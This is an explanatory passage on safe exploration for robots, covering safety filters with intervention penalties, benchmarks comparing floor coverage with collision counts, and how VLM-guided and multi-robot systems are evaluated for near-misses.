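Exploring in simulation avoids real accidents during training. But the agent learns to avoid stairwells only if the simulator includes them and a fall lowers its reward. If a fall just starts a new run in a different building, falling may even give a curious agent more surprises.

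### Filters that override unsafe actions

A safety filter lets a policy propose any action and blocks the dangerous ones. Calzolari, Sumathy and colleagues (2025), in *Platform-Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Framework for Safe Exploration of Cluttered Environments*, combined one with a trained explorer that sees its surroundings as a graph. The points of the graph are the frontiers and the cells the robot could enter next, and an attention mechanism learns which of them matter. Each step works like this:

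1. The policy proposes a move to one of the eight neighbouring cells, or no move.
2. The filter checks on the robot's map whether this would hit an obstacle, leave the area or cut a corner.
3. If the move is unsafe, the filter replaces it with the safe move whose direction is closest.

During training, the agent received a reward for discovering new cells. When it found none, it could still receive some reward for approaching a promising frontier. Whenever the filter intervened, the agent received −1 instead of its usual reward.

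Calzolari and colleagues tested the policy on 100 random maps, each 50 by 50 metres with 45 round obstacles. It covered 95% of the map in a median of about 605 steps, and more than 99% after 1,000 steps. Policies trained with other versions of the reward, including those without the penalty, did no better, so learning to avoid interventions didn't reduce coverage.

Policies trained with the penalty generally needed fewer interventions than those trained without it. The researchers plot the intervention rates but give no exact figures in the text. Without the penalty, the filter corrects a bad move without directly lowering the agent's reward, so the agent has little reason to learn to avoid obstacles itself.

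Two robots can look equally safe on coverage and collision scores even if one attempts many more dangerous moves. Suppose each robot covers 95% of a building in 1,000 steps without a collision, but a safety filter overrides 5 dangerous moves by the first and 200 by the second. If the filter misses one dangerous move in a hundred in real buildings, and each miss causes an accident, the expected number of accidents per 1,000 steps is about 0.05 for the first robot and 2 for the second.

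The number of interventions also depends on the building and the filter. In the researchers' tests, it rose with more obstacles and fell in larger areas. A very cautious filter often overrides harmless moves. Intervention counts are therefore comparable only between policies tested in the same places with the same filter. Evaluators can also switch the filter off in simulation and count the collisions.

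A filter can protect a robot only from dangers that its sensors detect. A laser scanner that points straight ahead would not detect a stairwell, so the filter could let the robot drive over the edge. Calzolari and colleagues also tested their system on a four-legged robot, which covered more than 95% of a 4-by-5-metre arena in a median of 13 steps. But the obstacles were upright blocks, which a laser scanner detects easily, and laboratory cameras supplied the robot's true position.

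Too much caution can keep a robot from completing its search. *PA-SaR* (Dimša, Grouev and colleagues, 2026), a study of simulated rescue robots, discusses controllers that keep a safety margin around the planned path in case something pushes the robot off course. A fixed margin large enough for the worst disturbance can rule out a passage that would be safe in calmer conditions, so some newer controllers adjust the margin to the place. The study found a tradeoff between avoiding collisions and completing the search. *BubbleCBF* (2026), a paper on another safety filter, reports deadlocks as well as collisions. In a deadlock, the robot stands still until its 60 seconds run out, so it stays safe but makes no progress on the search.

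### Coverage and collisions in the same test

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CleanUpBench*, measured both coverage and collisions for ten programs that control simulated cleaning robots in 20 indoor scenes. Here, coverage is the share of the accessible floor that the robot's body passed over. These are five of the programs:

| Program | Floor covered | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| m-explore, frontier exploration | 8% | 0.01 |
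| Chebyshev, a simple sweeping rule | 42% | 6 |
| CA-DRL, a trained navigation policy | 54% | 81 |
| REMANI, a planner for picking up objects | 57% | 2 |
| PRIMAL2, trained for several robots | 69% | 0.04 |

The frontier program looks the safest, but it explored very little. CA-DRL covered slightly less floor than REMANI and had about 40 times as many collisions. PRIMAL2 had the best coverage and very few collisions, so coverage and safety don't always conflict. However, it used several robots, and its collision count is 0.04 in the paper's table but 0.40 in the text.

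The program counts a collision at every time step in which the robot overlaps a fixed obstacle, so one long scrape along a wall can count as dozens of collisions. Four of the 20 scenes also contain moving obstacles, which a robot could hit without affecting its score. CA-DRL's average speed, 1.12 metres per second, is more than twice the robot's stated maximum, which suggests a problem with the simulation or the measurements.

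Vision-language models (VLMs) make collisions more likely because they respond slowly and don't calculate how a robot will move. *CORAL* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for underwater robots that survey oyster reefs. The VLM only chooses the next destination, whereas in the earlier system DREAM the robot depended on the VLM at every step. A separate low-level controller runs continuously, simulating the robot's possible movements and checking them for collisions, most thoroughly close to the robot.

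CORAL had no collisions in the comparison with DREAM. It also raised coverage by 14 percentage points, to about 94%, and needed 57% fewer VLM calls. The low-level controller probably accounts for much of the drop in collisions, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, because CORAL also changes how the VLM chooses destinations. The simulation gave the controller perfect depth readings and object labels, which made its task easier than it would be in murky water.

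CORAL also checks the VLM's choices before the robot acts on them. It rejects destinations that lie behind the robot or lead away from the line of oyster clusters, then prompts the VLM to choose again. Wu and colleagues say that the VLM gives invalid destinations in a "non-negligible fraction of queries". These errors aren't necessarily dangerous, but a count of zero collisions doesn't show them.

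A robot can also avoid a collision by luck. *SEAMLiS* (2026), a paper on teams of exploring robots, counts a run as successful only if the team covers 98% of the free space without a collision. It separately counts how often any part of a robot enters space that the robot hasn't yet seen. If a robot turns a blind corner and nobody happens to be there, the run can still count as a success, but the robot's entry into unseen space is counted as a violation.
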